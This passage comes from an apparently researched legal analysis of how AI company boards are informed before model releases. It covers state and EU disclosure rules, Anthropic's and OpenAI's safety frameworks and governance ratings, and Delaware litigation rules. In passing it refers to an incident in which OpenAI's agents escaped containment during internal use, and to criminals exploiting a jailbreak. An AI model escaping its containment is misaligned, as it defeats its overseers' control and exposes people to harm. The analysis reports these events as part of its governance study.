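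New York's law differs from California's in two ways that matter to directors. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of the company's approach, so New York leaves less room for vague promises. New York also requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of knowing enough to reasonably believe so. A board committee that meets every six weeks would often hear about an incident long after the regulator did, unless managers had orders to tell both at once.

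### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the EU law can cover a model that SB 53 does not.

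The code of practice offers one way to meet these duties. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool that independent experts wrote and the EU's AI Office published in final form on July 10, 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it that summer. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to write a report on each covered model before putting it on the EU market. The company must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, how it decided to release the model, and under what foreseeable conditions its justification would fail. Anthropic's template for risk reports omits the last item. Directors of a signatory can ask for their company's report.

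The code comes closer than either state law to giving the board a role. Signatories must divide responsibility for systemic risk among several levels of the company, the first of which is oversight. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, oversight can fall to the company's management body "in its supervisory function" or to an independent council or similar body. Many European companies have a separate supervisory board. A Delaware company has one board that both makes decisions and supervises the officers, so the phrase naturally refers to its ordinary directors. But because an independent body can oversee the risk instead, a company could follow the code without telling its directors about a particular release.

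Providers can be fined for breaking the AI Act, but not for breaking the code alone. The European Commission's power to fine them was due to begin in August 2026. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

### Federal preemption

A federal statute could override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly defers to any that does. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed such a statute.

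In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft that would have blocked some state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also contained requirements for frontier models, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these requirements with the state laws. In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also impose a "duty of care" on AI companies, separate from the one Delaware directors owe. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan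 AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November elections, though a federal standard may follow once Democrats control both chambers in January. The details would matter to boards because if Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, California could no longer make companies follow their own frameworks.

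### Documents the company must already have

A board can't easily call a document unavailable if the law requires the company to write it. This helps stockholders who claim that directors approved a release without informing themselves, but it helps less when the document is due after the vote. If the directors vote on March 1 for a launch on March 8, California's transparency report isn't due until March 8, and the directors can truthfully say that it did not exist when they voted.

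The company's framework must explain how the company reviews the risk assessments behind the report when deciding on a release, and the company must follow the framework. The assessments should therefore exist when the company decides, and any directors who vote on the release could ask for them. They could also ask for passages that the company plans to cut from the public version to protect trade secrets or security. The confidential summaries on internal use may be even more valuable, because they cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped and which boards rarely review.

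A stockholder must show more than that the documents were available to directors, because directors may still rely on a head of safety who explains the assessments aloud. The statutory documents also leave out serious dangers that don't meet the legal definition of catastrophic, such as the gang's attack on the hospital, so a packet containing only what California requires would be a poor basis for a decision.

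### When a broken promise breaks the law

Suppose again that a company's framework promises outside testers two weeks to attack the final model, but a footnote in the board packet shows that they had four days with an earlier version. If the promise concerns catastrophic risk and the company is a large developer under SB 53, breaking it probably violates California law. Directors who read the footnote can no longer assume that a court would treat the reduced testing as a business choice.

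That makes the footnote a possible red flag, though the warning must still be clear enough, and close enough to the later harm, to suggest that directors consciously ignored their duty. The footnote might qualify if criminals later used a jailbreak that two weeks of testing would probably have found, but a framework review that was one week late would not. The directors must also recognize the violation, so they need to know what the company promised in its framework. Managers could attach a page to the packet listing each promise that applies to the release, whether the company kept it, and who checked.

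The company may be able to avoid breaking its promise by changing its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the modified framework and a justification. Managers could shorten the test on Monday, launch on Tuesday and announce the change four weeks later. California might argue that the company still had to follow the published version until then, and the act does not clearly settle this. A board can protect itself by requiring managers to report any such change to it before the launch.

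The duty to follow a framework also gives companies a reason to promise less. A promise of "appropriate" outside testing is much harder to break than a promise of two weeks of it, so the more careful company may face the greater legal risk, at least in California.

### Promises that no law requires

Some promises fall outside these laws. A company might announce in a blog post that it will give outside researchers a month to test every new model, or add a section on fraud to its safety framework. SB 53 requires a company to follow its protocols for catastrophic risk, so it probably covers neither promise. If managers openly drop the testing period and explain why, the directors can usually treat the change as a business decision, even if they think it unwise.

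A broken voluntary promise could still be a red flag if the company hid the breach or if the breach warned of serious harm to the company. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a listed company that tells investors it ran tests it had skipped may violate securities law, even if no law required the tests. If OpenAI's directors learned that staff had skipped a promised containment check before testing another powerful agent, they would find the warning hard to dismiss after the July break-in. Stockholders would still face the argument that this was a business risk, so a claim based only on a voluntary promise would be weak.

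The EU code falls in between. A signatory that breaks it may still comply with the AI Act in another way, so a breach of the code doesn't prove a violation of the Act. But directors who learn of a breach should ask how else the company is complying, and if nobody can tell them, they have reason to suspect that it is breaking the Act.

SB 53 therefore gives managers a reason to move a promise about catastrophic risk out of the framework and into a blog post. The public would see the same words, but the company would no longer have a legal duty to follow them. When managers propose a new version of the framework, directors should ask which promises were removed and where those promises now appear.

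## What AI companies' safety frameworks send to their boards

Neither the state disclosure laws nor the EU code obliges a company to show its directors the safety evidence before a release. Each company makes that choice itself. Five questions bring out the differences:

1. Who decides on a release?
2. What does the board receive?
3. Does it arrive before or after the decision?
4. Can the board stop or reverse the decision?
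5. Can outsiders check?

Published documents only partly show what boards are told, because board packets and minutes are not public. A chief executive can brief directors without a written policy, so they may hear about every launch in advance even if the company's framework never mentions the board.

A promise in a safety framework doesn't prove that the directors were informed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, says it is very hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to disclose so little.

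Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough to fill in most of the answers:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main documents | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework (April 2025), memorandum with California (October 2025), Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates |
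| What the board receives | Risk Reports with internal feedback, every three to six months | Whatever its safety committee asks for, plus major changes to the governance framework |
| Before or after the decision | After, unless marginal risk plays a major role | No set time |
| Power to stop a release | No stated veto over ordinary releases | The safety committee can halt any release |
| Outside checks | Outside review of some Risk Reports, and a yearly review of procedure | Outside experts, when OpenAI chooses to consult them |

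### Anthropic's Risk Reports

At Anthropic, staff who know each subject assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders criticize the draft. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then judge whether the assessment is adequate and make the resulting decisions about development and release. Once they have approved the report, and not before, they have to share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors.

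This can leave a long gap between a launch and the report that covers it. Suppose Anthropic had launched a model on September 1, 2026, about two weeks after its August report. The next report would be due between mid-November and mid-February, so the directors could wait eleven weeks to five and a half months for it. A report's cutoff date can be up to 30 days before publication, so a model launched just after the cutoff could go about seven months before a Risk Report covered it.

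Anthropic promises a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model, which partly fills the gap. For a comparable advance in a model that only its own staff use, the company has 30 days to produce the analysis after it recognizes the danger. That is slow, since the whole episode of OpenAI's escaped agents took 24 days. The policy's steps for approving a report and notifying the board apply to Risk Reports, and it sets no route to the directors for these separate analyses. A director could first read one on launch day, along with everyone else.

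The main exception is when a decision depends heavily on marginal risk. The board and the Trust must then both approve the Risk Report. Because the directors are making their own decision, the duty of care applies in addition to the duty of oversight.

The policy does not define when marginal risk plays a "major role," and it leaves judgment calls about its meaning to the Responsible Scaling Officer. An officer whose own approval would otherwise be final can thus decide whether the board gets a vote. Directors could reduce this problem by asking that each report state, in one sentence, whether the company would go ahead even if no competitor had a similar model. If it would not, marginal risk is playing a major role.

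The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy itself, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, so under that process the directors would have approved new rules about once a month. Some of the changes were small, but others were not. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic committed in the original policy to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. In February it replaced that commitment with plans it expects to carry out alone and recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow by itself. A director voting on that version needed to know that the original commitment was being removed, which a clean copy of the new text would not have shown.

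In October 2024 Anthropic chose not to have its board pre-approve evaluations, because its most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical. That is a fair reason for keeping directors out of the choice of individual tests, but they could still approve the main counting rules.

Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer could find that a Risk Report never reached the board, but would not assess whether the report was right. Outside experts who review a report's reasoning receive it within a week of when the directors do and have 30 days to comment, so a director who reads it promptly won't have their opinion yet. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board's review.

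### The board's safety committee and the October filing

The registration statement for Anthropic's stock offering adds a few details that the policy lacks. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes the release process set out in the statement. Before each release, the Frontier Red Team analyzes model abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company decides case by case and may delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee the safety and security of models.

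The analysis before each release is valuable because it is done for each launch rather than on a fixed schedule. It also covers cyber risk, which the Responsible Scaling Policy no longer names. But the description does not specify whether or when the committee sees the analysis. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for the board to have the final say on releases. Anthropic has previously described its board as the body that signs off on new frontier models, but the current policy does not assign the directors that task.

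Even without the mandate, the directors have final authority and could order Amodei to wait two weeks. But they would first need to know that there was something to wait for, and the policy does not guarantee that they will be told.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the committee had two members in October: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither has made a career in AI research, but Narasimhan is used to judging trial data that a company's own scientists present, which is close to what the committee needs to do. After *Clovis*, that experience would also make it harder for him than for most to claim that he had misunderstood a footnote. A committee of two is small for the amount of work that Boeing's safety committee took on.

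### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust is meant to have five members, and it can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Those votes also count in electing the other three directors.

The Trust has gained some rights to information that the board lacks, at least on paper. According to Anthropic's list of policy changes, the company has had to brief the Trust regularly since April 2026 on model training, evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses. The policy doesn't promise the board regular briefings. The Trust can also demand an outside review of any Risk Report. The reviewers need the Trust's approval, while the board is only consulted on the choice.

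Anthropic's directors have the legal authority to stop an ordinary release, but they may receive less information than the trustees, who can't stop one. The trustees could pass a concern to the directors they elected, or replace them, though replacing directors is a clumsy way to delay a launch briefly. The board may well receive the same briefings in practice. If it doesn't, the directors can ask for them. Staff have already prepared these briefings for the Trust, so they should easily count as reasonably available information, and a board that voted on a release without requesting them would have trouble explaining why.

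The trustees' backgrounds also affect how useful the briefings are. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July (Anthropic, 2026), and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs followed in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it. His first point is fair, but the power to order an outside review partly addresses it, since trustees who can't judge an evaluation themselves can ask someone who can.

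The public learns little about how the Trust uses these powers. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary by the trustees. According to Sharma, outside stockholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes, alone or as a group, for a year before suing and keep them until the case ends. Very few investors will qualify at a company that expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

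### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety framework, staff compile one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards it needs. They submit both to the Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the remaining risk and recommends what to do. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues note that managers can also decide without the group's participation.

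The board oversees these decisions through its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can review managers' decisions and require reports from them, and the board can reverse them. The October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general confirmed the committee's power to halt a release. It also gave the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, the right to observe OpenAI Group's board meetings and to receive the safety information given to its directors.

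Kolter, a professor of machine learning, sits only on the board of the nonprofit Foundation. Delaware's attorney general noted this separation when her office finished its own review of the reorganization that month. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and observes the Group's board without a vote. But many of the Foundation's other directors also serve on the Group's board, and Aprill told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

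The committee has more power over a launch than any document gives Anthropic's board, but no document requires OpenAI to send it briefing materials. OpenAI does not commit to sending it the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation a certain number of days before a release, or to telling it when the group was divided. The committee may review a model but has no stated duty to do so. Although it is hard to think of a stronger case for a review than Astra's Critical rating, the published rules don't make clear whether the committee had to see the evidence behind that rating before OpenAI released the model.

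Kolter's testimony about the delays the committee has caused suggests that it does not wait for documents to arrive. This testimony is better evidence of OpenAI's practice than anything in its frameworks, but it covers only one chair's tenure. A less inquisitive successor could ask for nothing and approve everything without breaking OpenAI's published rules. Anthropic's schedule depends less on individual directors, because they receive the Risk Reports whether or not they ask.

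OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so there may be a new version to check before relying on this route. In mid-November, Stokel-Walker still described the same order of decisions, with the chief executive making the final one.

### OpenAI's governance framework and its three boards

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU code. It leaves the details of release decisions to the Preparedness Framework. Its additions mostly concern who is told when the rules change.

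OpenAI presents material changes in this framework to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the company's most capable models in the EU. The Irish board oversees systemic risk for the purposes of EU law. Both bodies receive the changes "for oversight," which is weaker than the approval that Anthropic's policy requires from its board.

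The directors of OpenAI Group, the Delaware company that runs the business, have no stated part in this procedure, though stockholders would most naturally sue them over a release. They may learn everything from colleagues who sit on both boards, but a director who serves only on the Group's board would need to ask. A corporation can assign this work to a committee of its parent's board, but the Group's directors still owe their own duty of oversight. They can't easily show that they have a reporting system if every safety report goes only to another company's committee.

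The framework has a similar gap for incidents. OpenAI's response plan covers how staff detect a safety incident, rate its severity, notify the "appropriate internal teams" and report it to the authorities by the legal deadline. The published summary gives no deadline for telling any board, though the full plan, which is not public, may contain one. Boeing aims to tell its board within 24 hours, and OpenAI could easily publish a similar target.

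Under the framework, OpenAI also writes the justification that the EU code calls for, for each covered model whose remaining risk it accepts. The justification draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and includes the conditions under which it would fail. This is probably the closest thing at OpenAI to the written argument that a board needs before a vote. A committee that asked for it a week ahead could read the case for release and ask whether testing had already turned up any of the facts that would defeat it.

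### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, published the fullest comparison of the other large developers. They graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment, with "we will" earning more than "we may." One researcher graded the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

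These are the results for the largest American developers on governance:

| Company | Clear rules for release decisions | Someone who can challenge managers | Internal audit | Governance overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 0% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 10% or less | 50% | 25% |
| Amazon | 75% | 10% or less | 0% | 21% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% or less | 10% | 16% |
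| Meta | 75% | 25% | 0% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% or more | 10% or less | 10% | 12% |

Most of these companies explain fairly clearly how they decide whether to release a model, but they are much worse at assigning anyone to challenge those decisions. Boards need such people because directors who rely on managers for nearly all their information are unlikely to find the flaws in a recommendation that nobody inside the company was asked to challenge.

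The frameworks in the study mostly leave release decisions to executives. Microsoft delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives. Amazon's testers report any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Meta refers to a leadership team. Google DeepMind mentions governance reviews without saying who does them, and xAI's rules for deciding are vague.

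A company can score well for reporting risks to senior management and the board without committing to tell its board anything. Stelling and colleagues graded companies on this criterion and gave OpenAI and Anthropic 75% each and Amazon 50%. OpenAI's score was based on its reports to the Safety Advisory Group, and Amazon's on its reports to executives. Of the three, only Anthropic earned its score partly by promising to share something with directors.

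The low scores at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon may partly reflect the companies' size. Google DeepMind is one part of Alphabet, and a framework that an AI laboratory writes about its own work can easily cover only the laboratory's own reviews. Alphabet's directors may receive a risk summary through channels outside the framework. The distance is still a problem because a warning has to pass through more managers, each with other products to worry about, before it reaches a director. Delaware law also would not govern the duties of all these boards, since Microsoft, unlike Amazon, is incorporated in Washington State.

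The study acknowledges several limits. It covers only the frameworks, so a company with careful internal practices but a thin framework scores badly. OpenAI, for example, could get no credit for the committee's power under the California memorandum, which is a separate document. The scores measure whether a commitment exists, not whether it works. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance with 38%.

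The researchers graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic has since rewritten. The old version earned a perfect score for specifying how often the company would test its models, in both elapsed time and growth in computing power. Version 3.4 sets a schedule for reports instead. The Trust, however, has gained its briefings and its say over outside reviewers. SB 53 now requires large developers to describe their internal governance, so the other companies' current frameworks probably contain more than the versions in the table. A director should start from the current version of a framework and use the study as a list of things to look for.

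The study's "peer ceiling" may be its most useful number for such a director. A company that copied the best governance provision from each of the twelve frameworks would score 75% in governance, while the median company scored 20%, a wider gap than in any other area. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks of frontier models, but a board that wants a risk committee, a named risk officer or an independent audit can copy one that already exists.

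### System cards and what a director needs

A company writes a system card to explain a decision it has already made, so the card serves a different purpose from a board paper. It does cover the right model, and the company has to produce something like it anyway. It can also run to well over a hundred pages of evidence that a board would find hard to commission for itself.

| What a director needs before a vote | What a system card normally offers |
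| --- | --- |
| Results in time to change the decision | Results on launch day |
| A recommendation, with the reasons against it | An account of why the company released the model |
| The alternatives, including a delay | The option the company chose |
| Qualified colleagues' objections | Usually none |
| Weaknesses in security and safeguards | What is safe to tell attackers |
| What has changed since the tests | A description that depends on the company's choice of version |

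Anthropic aims to make its Risk Reports more thorough than its system cards, and in exchange publishes them less often. This works badly for a board because a typical new model gets a system card at launch and a Risk Report only later, and the policy requires Anthropic to send directors only the Risk Report. The policy alone therefore does not ensure that directors receive either document before the model is released.

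Directors can fix most of this without waiting for a new policy. A system card published on launch day must exist as a draft some days earlier, so the board or its safety committee can ask for the draft a week before the vote. The draft would supply the evidence, and a short memorandum would have to add what managers recommend, who disagrees, what else the company could do, and which tests are unfinished.

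The directors should then ask for a list of the changes between the draft and the published card. Some changes will correct errors, and some will protect secrets. The directors should ask about any change that softens a finding, because the public will rely on a milder version than the one they voted on. If the softer wording misstates a catastrophic risk, it may also violate SB 53, and the directors will have had the evidence in their packet.

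A draft card would still omit the cost of delaying a release. Sharma suggests that before a board approves a launch, the chief financial officer should model a 90-day postponement: which computing bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and how the delay affects cash, forecasts and pay. He calls the 90 days a stress test, not a standard. The same exercise would give a board the cost of waiting, which it needs to decide whether to run a further two-week test. It is better to have that figure before the safety team asks for more time, while nobody has a reason to exaggerate it.

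## Whether the duty can be enforced, and the case against relying on it

Stockholders who sue over a badly informed release will probably never get a ruling on whether the directors were grossly negligent. The board controls the company's legal claims, including claims against its own members, and most large companies' charters free directors from paying damages for carelessness. Each rule has a sensible purpose, but together they keep most duty-of-care claims from reaching trial.

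### The path of a claim

Suppose the board approved an agent after a ten-minute briefing, the company then lost $5 billion, and a pension fund that owns some of the stock wants the directors to pay.

The company suffered the loss, so the claim belongs to the company. The fund can bring the claim only on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, and the company keeps any money the fund wins. Under section 327 of Delaware's corporation code, the fund must have owned stock when the directors approved the launch. Courts also require it to keep its stock until the case ends. A hospital that the agent harmed can sue the company, but it can't sue the directors for breaching their duty to the company.

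Directors normally decide whether their company sues anyone. The fund must therefore either ask the board to sue (a "demand") or persuade a judge that asking would be futile. Asking is usually a mistake, because a stockholder who makes a demand concedes that the directors can decide fairly, and the business judgment rule then protects their refusal. To show futility, the fund has to put specific facts in its complaint before it can question a single witness. In a 2021 case about Facebook, the Delaware Supreme Court told judges to ask three questions about each director:

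1. Did the director gain a material personal benefit from the alleged wrong?
2. Is the director substantially likely to be liable for it?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who gained such a benefit or is likely to be liable?

The fund can go ahead without a demand if the answer to any question is yes for at least half of the board.

The fund has good evidence that the directors were careless, but if the charter frees them from damages for carelessness, they are unlikely to be liable however careless they were. The Facebook ruling confirmed that a claim of this kind does not excuse a stockholder from first demanding that the board sue. Unless the directors had a personal stake in the launch, the judge would dismiss the case without deciding whether ten minutes was enough.

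The fund would get further with facts suggesting disloyalty, such as an email in which the directors agreed not to look at the results until after the launch. Even then, the board could appoint a committee of uninvolved directors, which could investigate and ask the court to end the case. Claims that survive usually settle. Insurers, not the directors, paid the $237.5 million settlement in the first Boeing case.

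### Records under section 220

The fund needs inside information to write its complaint. Section 220 of the corporation code lets stockholders inspect some company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing. The law firm Fox Rothschild describes an older case in which the Court of Chancery ordered the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen to produce board-level documents about opioid investigations.

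In March 2025 the Delaware legislature narrowed the right by adopting a closed list of records. Applied to a model release, the list works out roughly as follows:

| Record | Can the fund get it? |
| --- | --- |
| Minutes of board and committee meetings | Yes |
| Papers the directors received for a vote on the release | Yes |
| Papers for a briefing that led to no board action | Doubtful |
| Directors' questionnaires about their independence | Yes |
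| An engineer's email to the head of safety | Normally no |
| Test results that never reached the board | Normally no |

The stockholder must also act in good faith. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes two exceptions to the list. If the company lacks some of the listed records, the court may order it to produce their "functional equivalent," so a board gains little by keeping no minutes. The court may also order further records if the stockholder has a "compelling need" for them and they are necessary and essential to the purpose.

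The fund can therefore find out what the directors saw much more easily than what managers kept from them. The list would include minutes that record a ten-minute talk and no questions, but not the safety team's 2% estimate, because it never reached the board. The fund may not know that the estimate exists. It could learn of it from a whistleblower, a journalist or the company's published risk report, which is one reason the disclosure laws matter to stockholders as well as to the public.

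The list covers board papers only if they relate to an action the directors took. A board that hears about releases without voting on them may therefore expose fewer papers than one that votes, which gives boards an unfortunate incentive not to vote.

### Exculpation under section 102(b)(7)

The Delaware legislature first allowed charters to limit directors' liability in 1986, the year after *Van Gorkom*. Exculpation, as lawyers call it, is not automatic, so anyone considering a claim should read the company's charter first. It also can't cover conduct from before the clause took effect. In section 102(b)(7), the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* sets out how far such a clause can go:

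| Claim | Can the charter exempt directors? | Can it exempt senior officers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damages for carelessness, in a suit on the company's behalf | Yes | No |
| Damages for carelessness, in a stockholder's own suit | Yes | Yes |
| Damages for disloyalty, bad faith or knowingly breaking the law | No | No |
| Damages for a deal that gave the person an improper benefit | No | No |
| An injunction or other order without damages | No | No |

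A chief executive who is grossly negligent in approving a launch can therefore owe the company damages that the directors would not owe for the same mistake. The board may not want to sue its chief executive, but a later board might. If a release bankrupts the company, a trustee can take over its claims and decide independently whether to sue the officers.

Injunctions are of limited use. In principle, a stockholder could ask a court to postpone a launch until the directors had seen the test results. But the claim would still belong to the company, so the demand rule would apply. Few stockholders also learn of a launch early enough to go to court, though a staged release gives them more time. The case for an urgent order would be strongest just before a company published a model's weights.

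Loyalty claims survive in full. For a model release, the most likely claims are that directors had no reporting system, ignored a red flag, knowingly broke a disclosure law or approved the launch for their own profit. All are hard to prove.

### Section 367 and the public benefit companies

Stockholders of Anthropic and OpenAI Group can also sue on the ground that the directors failed to balance profit against the public benefit and the interests of people affected. Section 367 of the Delaware Code allows such a suit only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less.

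For companies of this size, the 2% and $2 million thresholds are far apart. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives an offering price of $83 and an opening price of $111.50, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. Two percent of that is more than $40 billion, while $2 million came to about 24,100 shares at the offering price and 17,900 at the opening price. Ordinary investors could meet the lower threshold by pooling their shares, since it would take only 400 people with $5,000 each. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for such investors.

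OpenAI has no public stockholders as of early December 2026. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company filed confidentially for an offering in June but said it had not decided on the timing. Altman later ruled out a listing this year. Plaintiffs must therefore hold the full 2% of OpenAI's stock. At the $852 billion valuation in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI arms race*, that is about $17 billion, or 8,500 times what Anthropic's stockholders need. Only a few very large investors could sue, and they are probably the least likely to complain that OpenAI cares too little about the public.

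Even if a plaintiff meets the threshold, section 365 protects directors who were informed and disinterested. The section also lets the charter's exemption cover a failure to balance, unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. The plaintiff must also satisfy the ordinary rules for derivative suits. For example, people who first bought Anthropic's stock in November generally can't sue on the company's behalf over models it released that summer.

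As worded, section 367 restricts only suits to enforce the balancing requirement. A stockholder with a single share can still bring an ordinary claim that the directors were uninformed or failed in their oversight. But the company would probably argue that a complaint about public safety is really a balancing claim.

### Pressure without a judgment

*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article about companies that adopt AI rather than develop it, describes directors' duty to act in the company's best interests as "rarely enforced." It argues that reputation and social expectations also shape what boards do. This is plausible for AI developers too, because they depend on scarce researchers and wary customers.

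Elon Musk's suit against Altman shows that a losing case can still reveal a lot. A federal jury ruled against Musk on May 18, but by then former OpenAI directors had testified that Altman misled them, according to Fortune (2026). The case also produced Sutskever's account of his memo and Kolter's testimony about delayed releases. Directors who know they may one day have to explain a release under oath have a reason to ask questions now, even if they will never pay damages.

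Going public adds pressure to disclose. Stavros Gadinis, the law professor who discussed the Twitter sale, told Ortutay that he expects much more information from Anthropic now that investors can question it, partly because the company wants their trust. Delaware also requires public benefit corporations to send stockholders a statement at least every two years. It must include the board's public benefit objectives, its standards for measuring progress, the facts about that progress, and the board's own assessment. A stockholder could compare the statement with what the company did, although the board sets the standards for judging itself.

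Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's Foundation can act without going to court because they can replace directors. The Trust's power to replace a majority is limited, though. Ortutay reports that it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove the seventh director, and that the founders will probably control that committee. Gadinis doubts that the Trust could always remove a majority. Fortune, discussing a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter on such guardians, counts only three companies that have ever had guardians able to override investors. One of the three failed badly, and another has already had one serious crisis. Three companies are too few to support a prediction, but the record isn't encouraging. At OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can also act on the company's October 2025 commitments without owning any stock.

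### Suits and threatened suits in late 2026

Several recent cases and arguments involve AI companies' boards or their dangerous models, but none asks whether a board knew enough to release a model:

| Case or argument | Target | Does it concern a release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Rosen v. Pichai* | Alphabet's directors and officers | No, training data |
| Criticism of Nvidia's board | Nvidia's directors | No, chip sales and the chief executive's ties |
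| Class action over Gemini 3.5 Pro | Alphabet | Yes, but it complains of delay |
| Public-interest groups' suit | Five AI developers | Only as part of a broader attack |

The suit against Alphabet's directors comes closest to the claims this kind of law allows. Phil Rosen, a stockholder, filed it in federal court in California on November 11 (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*). Rosen alleges that Alphabet's leaders let Google train its models on pirated books, copied music and recorded voices while describing the work as responsible. He also alleges that Alphabet overpaid for $169.6 billion of its own shares because investors did not know about the legal risk. He wants damages, the return of executives' pay and changes to the board's oversight. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* summarizes the case as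 one about ignored warnings. Apple's directors have faced a similar suit since August (Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*).

Rosen, like the Massey stockholders, accuses directors of adopting an unlawful strategy, which is meant to keep the claim outside the exemption for carelessness. Directors who honestly believed that the training was lawful would have a good defense. The allegations are unproven, and Alphabet had not responded when Rijo wrote.

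Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*, argue that Nvidia's directors are exposed to an oversight claim. The article concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of passing restricted chips to China, and the relationship between its head and Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia says that its review found no evidence of diversion. Sonnenfeld and Tian ask sensible questions, such as who conducted the review and whether they reported to independent directors. But they overstate the law when they suggest that directors must watch for themselves even when a risk was unforeseeable. A plaintiff has to prove that directors acted in bad faith, which is hard if nobody could have foreseen the risk.

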